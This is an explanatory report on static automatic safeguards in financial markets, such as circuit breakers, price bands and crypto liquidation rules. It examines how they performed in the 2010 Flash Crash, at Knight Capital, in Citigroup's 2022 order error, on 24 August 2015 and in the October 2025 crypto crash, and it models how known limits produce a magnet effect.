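# Static automatic safeguards facing adaptive, fast-acting systems

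## What are static automatic safeguards, and why are they used?

A static automatic safeguard is a limit that people set in advance and a machine enforces without waiting for their approval. A household circuit breaker, for example, cuts the power when the current in a wire rises above a fixed value, and the power stays off until somebody flips the switch back. Stock exchanges' computers similarly refuse trades at prices too far from recent ones, and halt trading altogether when prices fall far enough. These safeguards are static because their rules stay the same until people revise them, although a rule's output may change from minute to minute, as when a permitted range of prices follows the market.

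A static automatic safeguard has four parts: a measurement, a threshold at which it acts, an action, and a way of resetting. A household circuit breaker, for example, measures current, opens a switch when the current exceeds a rated number of amps, and is reset by hand. Each part can fail separately. A safeguard with a sensible threshold still fails if it measures the wrong quantity, and one that acts at the right moment may reset before the original problem is fixed.

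The main kinds of safeguard differ in the action they take. A hard limit refuses anything beyond a set value and leaves other activity alone. A circuit breaker halts activity for a while once the measured value reaches the threshold. A deliberate delay holds back every action for a fixed interval, whether or not anything looks wrong, so it has no threshold. A kill switch stops a system outright, or cancels all its outstanding orders, and normally leaves it stopped until a person restarts it. Many kill switches work only when a person presses them, and those are not automatic safeguards. One exchange may use several kinds at once. CME Group, a large US operator of futures exchanges, had at least two on its electronic platform in 2010, according to *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), which its executive chairman gave to a Senate subcommittee. "Price banding" was a hard limit that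 rejected orders priced well away from the market, and "Stop Price Logic" was a circuit breaker that suspended trading for five to ten seconds.

Most of the evidence on how these devices work comes from financial markets, so a few trading terms recur. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity, often with a worst acceptable price. Liquidity is how easily people can trade large amounts at once without moving the price much. Volatility is the size of price swings over a period. High-frequency trading is trading by programs that send and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second, usually holding small positions while trading very large volumes.

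### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% on the day. They then fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary that TraderPlanet reproduced. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, traded at one cent.

Some of the selling came from one fund manager's program, which was executing a large order in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of big US companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* says the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. It kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the two lessons from the regulators' final report: an automated sell order can set off extreme price moves,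 especially if its algorithm doesn't take price into account, and heavy trading volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity.

The fastest stretch came at 2:45:28 p.m., when the E-mini fell 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. Many traders had left stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a stated level. According to Duffy's testimony, a stop order for 150 contracts at 1062 pushed the price to 1060.25, which activated other stops that pushed it to 1059. Another 150-contract stop at that price took it to 1056, where more stops would have followed. CME's Stop Price Logic, which had a threshold of 6 points for this contract, then suspended trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter most kinds of order. The market reopened at 1056.75 and gained more than 40 points in three minutes. Duffy credited the pause with the recovery, but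 he headed the company that built the safeguard, and one episode with no comparison cannot show how much of the recovery the pause caused.

People worked much more slowly. On the day of the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), which regulates US stock markets, could say only that it and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, were reviewing "unusual trading activity". Five days later, a CFTC commissioner's statement, *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* (Chilton, 2010), was still calling for regulators to find out what had happened. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) dates the preliminary findings to twelve days after the crash and the joint report to 1 October, almost five months after it. Regulators could not have understood the crash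 in time to guide a decision within half a second, so somebody had to choose the five-second pause and the 6 points beforehand.

Other safeguards did not trigger that afternoon or had too little effect. The market-wide circuit breakers had thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, measured on the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell by just under 10%, and by Duffy's account, a fall of at least 20% was needed to halt trading at that hour. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some individual shares under its own rule, but other venues had no matching rule. Duffy believed that orders went to those venues instead, and that this was why shares such as Accenture kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover.

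### A price band at work

The exchanges first responded with a trial of circuit breakers for single stocks. According to the SEC, they filed a plan on 5 April 2011 to replace the trial with Limit Up-Limit Down, which has operated since 8 April 2013. It applies at every US trading venue, so orders can't avoid it by going to another venue, as they did with the New York Stock Exchange's rule. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the plan's current text.

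Suppose the share has traded at about $100 for the past five minutes. Its reference price, the average price of trades over that period, is then $100. For large companies with a share price above $3, the price band extends 5% either side of the reference price, so venues must block trades below $95 or above $105. A central processor recalculates the average continuously, but it publishes a new band only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and each new reference price stands for at least 30 seconds. If the average fell to $99.50, the band would stay the same, but if it fell to $99, the new band would run from $94.05 to $103.95.

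Suppose a burst of selling arrives while the band is still $95 to $105. Buyers withdraw until the lowest offer to sell is $95 and nobody will pay that much. The share then enters what the plan calls a limit state. The processor stops updating the band, and a 15-second clock starts. If, within those 15 seconds, buyers take everything on offer at $95 or the sellers cancel their offers, trading continues with a newly calculated band.

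Otherwise the exchange that lists the share must declare a five-minute trading pause, which applies to every venue. Traders can still post bids and offers, but nothing executes. The listing exchange then tries to reopen trading, normally through an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. If that price is $92, it becomes the next reference price, and the new band runs from $87.40 to $96.60.

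The mechanism combines a hard limit with a circuit breaker because a band alone could hold a share at the wrong price. A company may have announced news bad enough to make $92 the right price, and a band alone would still hold the share at $95. The pause and the auction let the price move to where traders now think it belongs. The plan also leaves one decision to human judgement. When the best bid has dropped below the band but no limit state has begun, the listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. Bands are wider for smaller companies (10%) and for very low-priced shares, and for large companies they double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

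Because the reference price follows the market, the band in effect measures how fast a price is moving. If a share falls from $100 to $80 at $1 a minute, with trades spread evenly, the five-minute average is about $2.50 above the current price. The lower limit, 5% below that average, stays below the current price throughout the fall. The share can therefore lose a fifth of its value in twenty minutes without touching its band.

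The market-wide circuit breaker handles falls of that sort when they hit the market as a whole. It compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close, which stays fixed all day, so a slow decline counts as much as a sudden one. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, gives the present thresholds as 7%, 13% and 20%. If the index closed yesterday at 6,000, today's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. A fall of 7% or 13% halts all trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., but not if it happens later. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. Under these rules, a drop like that of 6 May 2010, which had exceeded 9% by 2:45 p.m., would trigger the 7% halt.

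US exchanges have since adopted a much simpler safeguard for an overnight session that they scheduled to begin on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes a fixed price band, which runs from 20% below the lower of two reference prices to 20% above the higher. The reference prices are the day's official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. A share that closed at $100 and last traded in the evening at $104 can therefore trade between $80 and $124.80 until 4 a.m. Reaching the edge of the band doesn't trigger an automatic pause. MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026) calls the band "simply a limit, not a halt", because orders outside it fail while other trading continues. An official at the listing exchange can halt trading in a share, which then stays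 halted for the rest of the session.

The reasons the exchanges gave for this design in their filing help explain why people use static safeguards. No exchange had run such a session, so they had little data for designing anything more sophisticated. A single percentage for all ordinary shares is easy to understand, and private overnight venues already used 20%. The exchanges left out a pause because they expected too few traders at night for a decent reopening auction. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) puts overnight volume at 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026. The exchanges conceded that a band can stop a price from moving as far as real news would take it, but they thought protection against freak trades outweighed this drawback. They estimated from one private venue's records that the bands would affect about one security a night.

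### Three different speeds

The problem involves three timescales that need separate treatment, and describing it as a contest between fast machines and slow people conflates them.

An actor's speed includes both how fast it acts and how fast it adapts to the rule. In the E-mini futures market on 6 May 2010, trading happened within milliseconds, too fast for any human to step in. An actor adapts when its behaviour changes in response to the rule, whether because it learns, because its owners redesign it, or because strategies that happen to suit the rule make money and survive. A firm can rewrite a trading program in an afternoon, and a program that learns from its own results may adapt without being rewritten.

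Revising the rule also takes time. Limit Up-Limit Down came into operation almost three years after the crash that prompted it. Changing it ordinarily requires every participating exchange to sign and the SEC to approve. The exchanges filed one amendment on 24 October 2023, and the SEC rejected it nearly eleven months later, on 16 September 2024 (SEC, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment*, 2024). The overnight bands took ten weeks from filing to approval, with the exchanges unanimous and no public comments, which is probably about as fast as this procedure gets. The exchanges already expect to replace those bands and are aiming for the end of 2027.

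A limit can fail because it reacts too slowly or because traders adapt to it, and the two failures may look alike from outside. Suppose our $100 share crashes despite the safeguard. If the price fell to $95 and sellers did their harm there during the 15 seconds before the pause, the safeguard reacted too slowly. Engineers can address that by measuring more often, shortening the wait, or slowing traders down with a deliberate delay. But if a seller knew how the reference price works and spread the selling out so that the share lost $1 a minute, the safeguard would have failed even if it had reacted in a microsecond. The remedy then is to change what it measures or where its threshold lies. Traders may also adapt in the opposite direction and rush to sell because the limit is near, which is called the "magnet effect". Faster enforcement does not help with that either.

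A safeguard's history helps to show whether it is failing because it is too slow or because actors are adapting to it. A slow safeguard is too slow from the start, while one that actors are adapting to can work well at first and then get worse, even though nobody has changed it.

The Flash Crash provides evidence about how safeguards handle fast actors, but hardly any about how they handle adaptive ones. The big sell program took no account of price or circuit breakers, and the stop orders were fixed instructions. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-mini's audit trail, found that high-frequency traders traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before and did not cause the crash, though most US retail advisers in a June 2010 survey listed them among the main culprits. The five-second pause had been set long before, and it faced extremely fast actors that had learned nothing about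 it. A rule that takes months or years to revise faces a harder test against actors who learn within days or hours. Can a limit replace human response without itself adapting quickly?

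## Have automatic limits stopped failures that people were too slow to stop?

Fast failures are easier for automatic limits to handle than adaptive ones, and four well-documented cases show how the limits cope with speed. In two, a single firm flooded the market with unintended orders. In the other two, prices fell faster than people could respond. As far as regulators and researchers have established, nobody was trying to get round the limits. The limits stopped a good deal of harm that people would have missed, but they also let a lot of harm through, mostly for reasons unrelated to how quickly they acted.

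### Knight Capital: a limit with nothing attached to it

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a botched software update cost it more than $460 million, most of it from about 45 minutes of trading. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case against the firm.

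Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Old code on the router, unused since 2003, had relied on a counter to stop the splitting when the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code. In July 2012 a technician copied new software to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a flag that had switched on the old code. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old code ran and kept sending out small orders after the customers' orders were complete, because the counter no longer stopped it.

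The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The firm had several limits, but none could stop orders leaving the router. Its main checks for mistaken orders came earlier in the chain, and the 212 customer orders were valid when they passed through. A price limit rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it exempted orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as all 212 were. Even without that exemption, the limit would not have helped much, because the router could do plenty of damage at ordinary prices.

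Knight had also set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. At the average pace of that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in under a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Even a block at $200 million would have acted within about a minute and a half and prevented nearly all of the loss. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much money, so the technology was available.

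Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitor that did not show limits or raise alarms, and that lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

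A rule requiring better limits was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds and catch orders that duplicate earlier ones or look mistaken in price or size. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but it had not considered the effects of a router malfunction. In 2011 another Knight system had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data, and the firm had fixed only that system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

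### Citigroup: blocks and warnings on the same screen

Citigroup's London trading arm had hard limits on what its traders could send to the market, and on 2 May 2022 those limits blocked more than half of a very large mistaken order. Two UK regulators later fined the firm: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees market conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of large firms.

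According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. At about $7,684 a unit, this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total in a field that should have exposed the error, but a data feed was down and the system filled in a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected.

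A pop-up then listed 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 reported hard blocks and the rest were warnings that a trader could override. The trader overrode all the warnings at once without reading down the list, so only the hard blocks stopped any orders. They cancelled 58, worth $248 billion. A second box then gave the value of what was left, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

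The blocks missed the rest because Citigroup had set them very loosely and pointed them at individual orders. The main one refused any single order above $2 billion, which is more than 30 times the value of the whole basket that the trader had intended. The mistaken orders averaged about $1.3 billion each, so most of them fitted underneath. No hard block in London looked at the basket as a whole, although the firm's New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have cancelled everything. Citigroup added one within two weeks and tightened other limits:

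| What the system measured | Warning on 2 May | Hard block on 2 May | Hard block by 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | None | $4 billion |
| Value of each order | $50 million | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Order size relative to the share's average daily volume | 30% | None | 95% |

Another $7 billion of orders failed by luck, because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that slices large orders into small ones and spreads them over the day. As the slices went out, automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders, mostly because the orders were sending messages too quickly. Only eight were suspended by a control that halted trading in a share if its price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, during the turmoil at the start of the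 pandemic, and nobody had reviewed it in the two years since. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more orders.

The staff who normally watched these orders were on leave. The desk covering for them received 284 alerts about oversized orders and passed none of them on, while its staff called colleagues and checked newswires to find out why European shares were falling. A second monitoring team had software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent an email about the problem twenty minutes after it had ended.

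The trader noticed the error about eleven minutes after entering the basket, when a risk screen showed a large and growing negative position. The cancellation went through at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, a broad European index had fallen just over 4%, and the firm had lost $48 million. A person could stop this failure only because the slicing program, which was not built as a safeguard, had sold less than 1% of what it received in fourteen minutes.

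### 24 August 2015: over a thousand halts

A limit inside one firm checks only that firm's orders. Limits that cover a whole market act on prices that may be wrong or may simply reflect bad news, and on 24 August 2015 they did so more than a thousand times.

US shares opened sharply lower on Monday, August 24. According to the SEC's summary of its research note, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m., and had climbed back past its opening price by 9:40. The price bands of Limit Up-Limit Down triggered pauses in one security after another. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. These products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), averaged more than three halts each,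 so one pause was often not enough to settle the price.

An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do that, they need to know what the holdings are worth and be able to trade both the holdings and the fund. That morning they often could do neither. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Trading pauses in the funds then stopped dealers from trading those too. Some funds traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets, SEC chair Mary Jo White told a committee, according to Markets Media.

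The evidence does not fully support blaming the safeguards for the discounts. Each halt followed its rule, and together the halts got in the way of the trades that keep prices in line. But InvestmentNews points out that a popular fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 swung violently even though every Nasdaq share had opened on time. And 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

The stronger evidence is that some limits were based on skewed reference prices. When a security had no trades in its opening auction, its first reference price was the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Suppose a fund is worth $50, but nervous dealers bid only $30 and offer shares at $52. The midpoint is $41, and even a 10% limit allows trades only up to $45.10, so the safeguard blocks trades at the correct price. According to the SEC, the exchanges later found that most halts occurred in securities with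 no trade in the auction, and that this method often skewed the first reference price. They changed the rule in July 2016, nearly eleven months after the crash.

The market-wide circuit breaker had the opposite problem. It never triggered, because the published S&P 500 index never showed the 7% fall needed for a halt. The index used prices from each share's home exchange, and for shares that New York had not yet opened it still used Friday's. It showed a fall of 5.2% at worst, while up-to-date prices put the holdings of the largest S&P 500 fund down 8%. A slow manual procedure was supplying old prices to a fast automatic safeguard, so the measured fall stayed short of the threshold. It is hard to say whether a 15-minute halt would have helped, because the market was already recovering by 9:40.

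### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

Automatic limits on crypto exchanges take over customers' positions and close them, which goes much further than refusing or pausing trades. At 4:50 p.m. New York time on 10 October 2025, with traditional markets closed, Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff increase on China, as White recounts in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Crypto prices plunged, and exchanges liquidated a record $19 billion of positions that day, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

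Most of these were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and have no expiry date. A trader puts down a small deposit, called margin, and gains or loses as though holding a much larger amount of the coin. Exchanges such as Hyperliquid and Binance let strangers do this at all hours and often have no practical way to collect unpaid losses, so they try to close a losing position before its deposit runs out.

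In an example adapted from Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a trader deposits $1,000 and bets on a rise with 100 coins at $100 each, a position worth $10,000. A fall to $90 would use up the whole deposit, so the exchange sets its threshold at $91. If the price reaches $91, the exchange's computer starts selling without asking the trader, which is called liquidation. The deposit covers the loss as long as the sale brings in at least $90 a coin.

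The sale may fail because too few people are buying, so exchanges have a backup. According to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, the threshold for a forced sale is between 1.25% and 16.7% of the position's value, depending on the coin. If the account falls below two-thirds of that threshold, a shared fund takes over the position and what remains of the deposit. On BitMEX, another exchange, an insurance fund pays for losses larger than the deposit.

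Now suppose the price drops to $88 before anyone can sell. The trader has lost $1,200 on a deposit of $1,000, leaving $200 unpaid. If the insurance fund cannot cover it, the exchange's last step is to take the money from a trader who was winning, which is called auto-deleveraging. Under the rules in Binance's *What Is Auto-Deleveraging (ADL) and How Does It Work?* (2019), the exchange picks a trader who had bet on a fall and closes that position at $90, the price at which the loser's deposit runs out exactly. Someone who had sold 100 coins at $100 then makes $1,000 instead of $1,200, and the difference covers the missing $200. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* describes a slightly different closing price. Both exchanges rank the winning traders by a formula that combines profit with leverage, meaning the size of the position relative to the money behind it, and start with the highest-ranked.

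On 10 October, Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging repeatedly to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, according to Chitra's figures. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* describes how exchanges could liquidate accounts before the owners reacted, and how frozen interfaces kept some people from managing their positions.

The mechanism is meant to protect the exchange's solvency and, through it, customers with no open positions, whom Hyperliquid's rules exempt from any share of the losses. It may also have calmed the crash somewhat. Liquidation involves selling, so it can push prices down to the next trader's threshold and set off a chain reaction. FTI Consulting blames leverage and auto-deleveraging together for such a spiral. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used Hyperliquid's public trading records to measure the chain reaction.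 By two of the paper's three methods, each dollar of forced selling set off only about 10 to 20 cents more, while a runaway cascade needs at least a dollar. One reason was that the exchange's backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling without sending it to the open market. This is good evidence against a runaway spiral inside Hyperliquid, but it doesn't cover selling that spread between exchanges.

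Some of the losses fell on traders who had limited their risk. A firm might own $10,000 of a coin and bet $10,000 on its fall, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. In a crash the bet becomes profitable, and auto-deleveraging closes it, leaving the firm with a falling coin and no protection. According to a BitMEX report covered by The Defiant, many trading firms ended up in this position and then withdrew from the market, leaving the fewest standing orders since 2022. BitMEX competes with the exchanges it was criticising, and Chitra credits it with introducing the ranking formula they used. But the basic complaint follows from the rules, which rank positions for closure by profit and leverage, because a hedge is very profitable in a crash.

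Chitra also estimates that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall, so a rule can act in time to protect an exchange but still be imprecise.

Binance had a separate problem with measurement. Three tokens that some customers had used as collateral briefly collapsed in price on Binance's own market, and its computers liquidated accounts based on those prices. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* places the worst of this after 21:36 UTC, at least 15 minutes after the wider market had hit bottom. Binance had paid affected users about $283 million by 12 October, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). People could do very little during the crash, but they could decide afterwards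 that some of the liquidations had been unfair.

### Where a limit sits, how tight it is and who can override it

Faster enforcement would have helped very little in any of these cases. Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to the order flow, and Citigroup's $2 billion limit did not apply to baskets. To stop a runaway program, a limit has to sit outside it, at the last point before its orders take effect, and measure the total that could do the damage. Knight's old code shows why the limit has to be outside the program. Its counter worked as a limit until an engineer moved it for unrelated reasons.

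How tight to make a limit depends on what happens when it acts by mistake. If a computer wrongly refuses an order, somebody can check it and send it again, so a firm can set such a limit close to normal business. Citigroup's new $4 billion block on baskets still looks loose, since it is almost three times the $1.4 billion that the firm actually sold. Wrongly closing a customer's hedge during a crash is much harder to undo. An exchange that liquidates earlier protects itself better but closes more positions that would have recovered, and no threshold prevents both exchange losses and unnecessary closures.

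Overrides are a problem mainly when the person who has just made the mistake can use them. The trader at Citigroup believed the basket was worth $58 million and had no reason to take the warnings seriously. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading firms, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, handle this better. Firms must check orders against limits on price, value and volume before sending them. They may release a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has approved it. Traders therefore can't override a limit just by clicking through a pop-up, and human judgement is reserved for unusual cases, where there is normally time for it.

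None of the four cases shows what happens when actors adapt to a limit. Knight's router and Citigroup's slicing program did not change their behaviour to avoid the controls around them, and both crashes ended too quickly for much learning. A smaller incident in the PRA's notice comes closer, although nobody involved meant any harm. In May 2018 a European exchange rejected a Citigroup order to buy 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit per order. Staff split it into two orders, each under the limit. Only the first reached the closing auction, without its matching sale, and it pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million. Citigroup then upgraded its software to check each exchange's limit before sending an order and keep its orders within it.

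## How can a known limit change behaviour before it is reached?

Like Citigroup, traders in a falling market know where the limits are, and this can change what they do while the price is still well above them.

Suppose an exchange closes for the day if the market falls 7%, and by noon the market is down 5%. The manager of a pension fund needs to raise cash by the evening and had planned to sell some shares late in the afternoon, when trading is busier. If the exchange closes first, the fund won't get its cash, so the manager sells at noon. The sale pushes the price down a little, which brings the threshold nearer and gives the next manager in the same position a stronger reason to sell. This magnet effect makes a 7% fall more likely than the same news would without the rule. It can happen without fast trading or any intent to harm the market, as long as people know about the rule and have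 a reason to avoid being unable to sell.

### Selling early to avoid being locked out

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models this worry formally. Its traders have to buy or sell for their own reasons, as the pension fund does, and have no special knowledge of what the shares are worth. They can trade early or late. The early period has less liquidity, as *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) notes, so they would normally do better to wait. A halt rule makes waiting risky, because a big price move could shut the market before they have traded. They therefore trade early, when the market is less able to absorb their orders, and the price can swing further than it would without the rule. This happens whenever a halt looks possible, even if none follows.

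Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that stops two markets at once, a large, liquid main market and a smaller "satellite". Some traders move to the satellite, and price swings shrink on the main market but grow on the satellite. A regulator who measured only the main market would see calmer prices and might conclude that the rule was working.

A simple calculation shows how much early selling could matter. Suppose the price follows a driftless random walk, so that at every moment it is as likely to rise as to fall. Let *d* be the distance to the limit, and *s* the standard deviation of the price move over the rest of the day. The chance of touching the limit before the close is

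2(1 − Φ(*d*/*s*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The formula doubles the chance of ending the day beyond the limit. A price that has just touched the limit is equally likely to finish above or below it, so for every path that ends beyond the limit, another touches it and recovers.

With the limit 1% away and *s* also 1%, the price has a 16% chance of finishing beyond the limit and a 32% chance of touching it. If traders rushing to close their positions make the price more volatile and raise *s* to 1.5%, the chance of touching the limit rises to about 50%, even though the news about the shares is the same.

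| Distance to the limit | Chance of touching it if *s* = 1% | Chance if *s* = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 74% |
| 1% | 32% | 50% |
| 2% | 5% | 18% |

The rush makes little difference very close to the limit, because the price would probably have touched it anyway. The last row probably overstates the effect, since traders who think a halt is unlikely have little reason to hurry. The 1.5% figure is only an illustration, and a proper model has to work out how much more volatile the price becomes. It also has to account for feedback, because a higher chance of a halt gives traders more reason to sell early, which raises the chance again. This process can settle at a point where the chance of a halt that traders expect equals the chance their selling produces.

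### A magnet effect without any need for cash

In Subrahmanyam's model, traders have to trade. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, published 2024) shows that a magnet effect can also arise in a model where investors need no cash, have no private information and are each too small to move the price. The figures below come from a detailed example in the paper's 2017 version.

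The model covers one day and one stock, which pays a single dividend when the day ends. News arrives continuously and moves the expected dividend, with a standard deviation of 3% over the day. Two groups of investors see the same news but disagree about how fast the dividend is growing. In the main example, one group is right and the other is too pessimistic by 2% a day. The disagreement is mainly a convenient way to give investors a reason to trade. Chen and colleagues point out that differences in risk tolerance or outside income would also work. Trading would then move risk to people who can bear it more easily.

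While the market is open, the optimists borrow money to buy extra stock. The pessimists sell short, which means that they sell borrowed stock and must buy it back later. These positions can be huge. The optimists own 90% of the wealth in the main example, and the model's formula implies that they start the day holding nearly three times as many shares as exist. They can do this without going bankrupt because they keep adjusting their holdings as the price moves. The price *S* is a weighted average of the two groups' valuations:

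1/*S* = *w*ₒ/*S*ₒ + *w*ₚ/*S*ₚ

Here *S*ₒ is the price if everyone were an optimist, *S*ₚ is the price if everyone were a pessimist, and *w*ₒ and *w*ₚ are the groups' shares of total wealth. The optimists hold 90% of the wealth, so the price is close to their valuation.

Chen and colleagues then add a circuit breaker to their model. If the price falls 5% below its opening level, the market closes until the stock pays its dividend. Investors cannot adjust their holdings during the closure, while the dividend could fall by any amount. An optimist with borrowed money could therefore lose everything, and investors will not accept even a tiny chance of that. By the time the market closes, the optimists must have repaid their loans and the pessimists must have bought back the stock they sold short. Each group then holds stock worth exactly its own wealth.

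For that to happen, the price has to be low enough for the pessimists to put all their money into the stock. The price at closure is therefore the lower of *S*ₒ and *S*ₚ, however little of the total wealth the pessimists own. The optimists expect this and start selling before the price reaches the threshold, and their selling helps drive the price down to it.

A quarter of the way through the day, volatility reaches 6% at the threshold, whereas without the circuit breaker it never gets much above 3%. The pessimists' valuation at that time is about 1.5% below the optimists', and as the price nears the threshold, it has to fall through most of that gap as well as respond to bad news. At the threshold, 1% of bad news takes about 2% off the price. Three-quarters of the way through the day, volatility peaks lower, at 4.5%, because investors would be stuck for less time if trading halted and have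 less left to disagree about.

Returns also become more negatively skewed, meaning that large falls become more likely than equally large rises. This happens because news moves the price more as it falls towards the threshold and less as it rises away from it. Trading increases near the threshold too, as investors unwind their positions.

Volatility increases most when the pessimists own very little, because the price then starts close to the optimists' valuation and has further to fall to reach the pessimists'. Anyone checking who owned the market on a calm day would see hardly any pessimists and might expect no trouble.

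To measure the magnet effect, Chen and colleagues compared the chance of reaching the threshold within 10, 30 or 90 minutes with and without the circuit breaker. The difference grows as the price approaches the threshold and disappears just before it, for the same reason as in the table above. "Magnet" is slightly misleading because the price isn't drawn downwards on average. An earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), mentions positive drift near the threshold. The price is low enough there that buyers can expect a gain. With the breaker, the price reaches the threshold more often because it swings more widely, and the upward drift offsets only a little of this.

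In this model, only the lower limit has a magnet effect. Pessimists also set the price when the upper limit closes the market, so the price rises more slowly than the good news would justify and becomes less volatile as it nears that limit.

Regulators can easily underestimate how often a new circuit breaker will halt trading. Price records from before its introduction come from a market without the magnet effect, so regulators who rely on them may set the threshold too tight. In the random-walk example, an estimate from those records would be a 32% chance of a halt, when the true chance is 50%. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen recommends wider thresholds for markets where ordinary news moves prices more, such as China's.

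Whether the circuit breaker succeeds also depends on how regulators measure success. It leads to fewer of the most extreme days, when the gap between the day's high and low exceeds 6.5%, but more days with a gap of 4.5% to 6.5% and more days of very high volatility.

### When investors gain or lose from the halt

In the 2017 version, Chen and colleagues concluded that a circuit breaker makes investors worse off because it stops them from sharing risk. In the published version, they found that it can make investors either worse or better off. If people trade mainly to share risk, a halt blocks trades that help both sides. If they trade mainly because some of them hold mistaken beliefs, a halt can help by stopping them from betting on those beliefs.

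In the 2017 example, the circuit breaker gives the mistaken investors very little protection. The investors with correct beliefs end the day with an average of 90.43% of all wealth without it and 90.36% with it, so the mistaken investors keep an extra 0.07 percentage points. The halt also removes the most extreme losses for the investors with correct beliefs, but it makes falls of more than a tenth in their share of wealth much more common, because closing the market fixes everybody's share just after the optimists have lost heavily.

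The circuit breaker rules out some very low prices during the day if the mistaken group overreacts to news. This benefit could be more important in practice because it could spare some borrowers from forced sales like those crypto exchanges carried out in October 2025.

The model probably makes the magnet effect look stronger than it would be in a real market, because its market stays closed until the end of the day, while most US halts last 15 minutes. Scaled roughly to 15 minutes, the pessimists' 2% a day is less than 0.1%, so the price would have a much smaller gap to fall through. The model therefore suits rules that end trading for the day much better than short pauses, unless traders expect one short pause to lead to a longer one.

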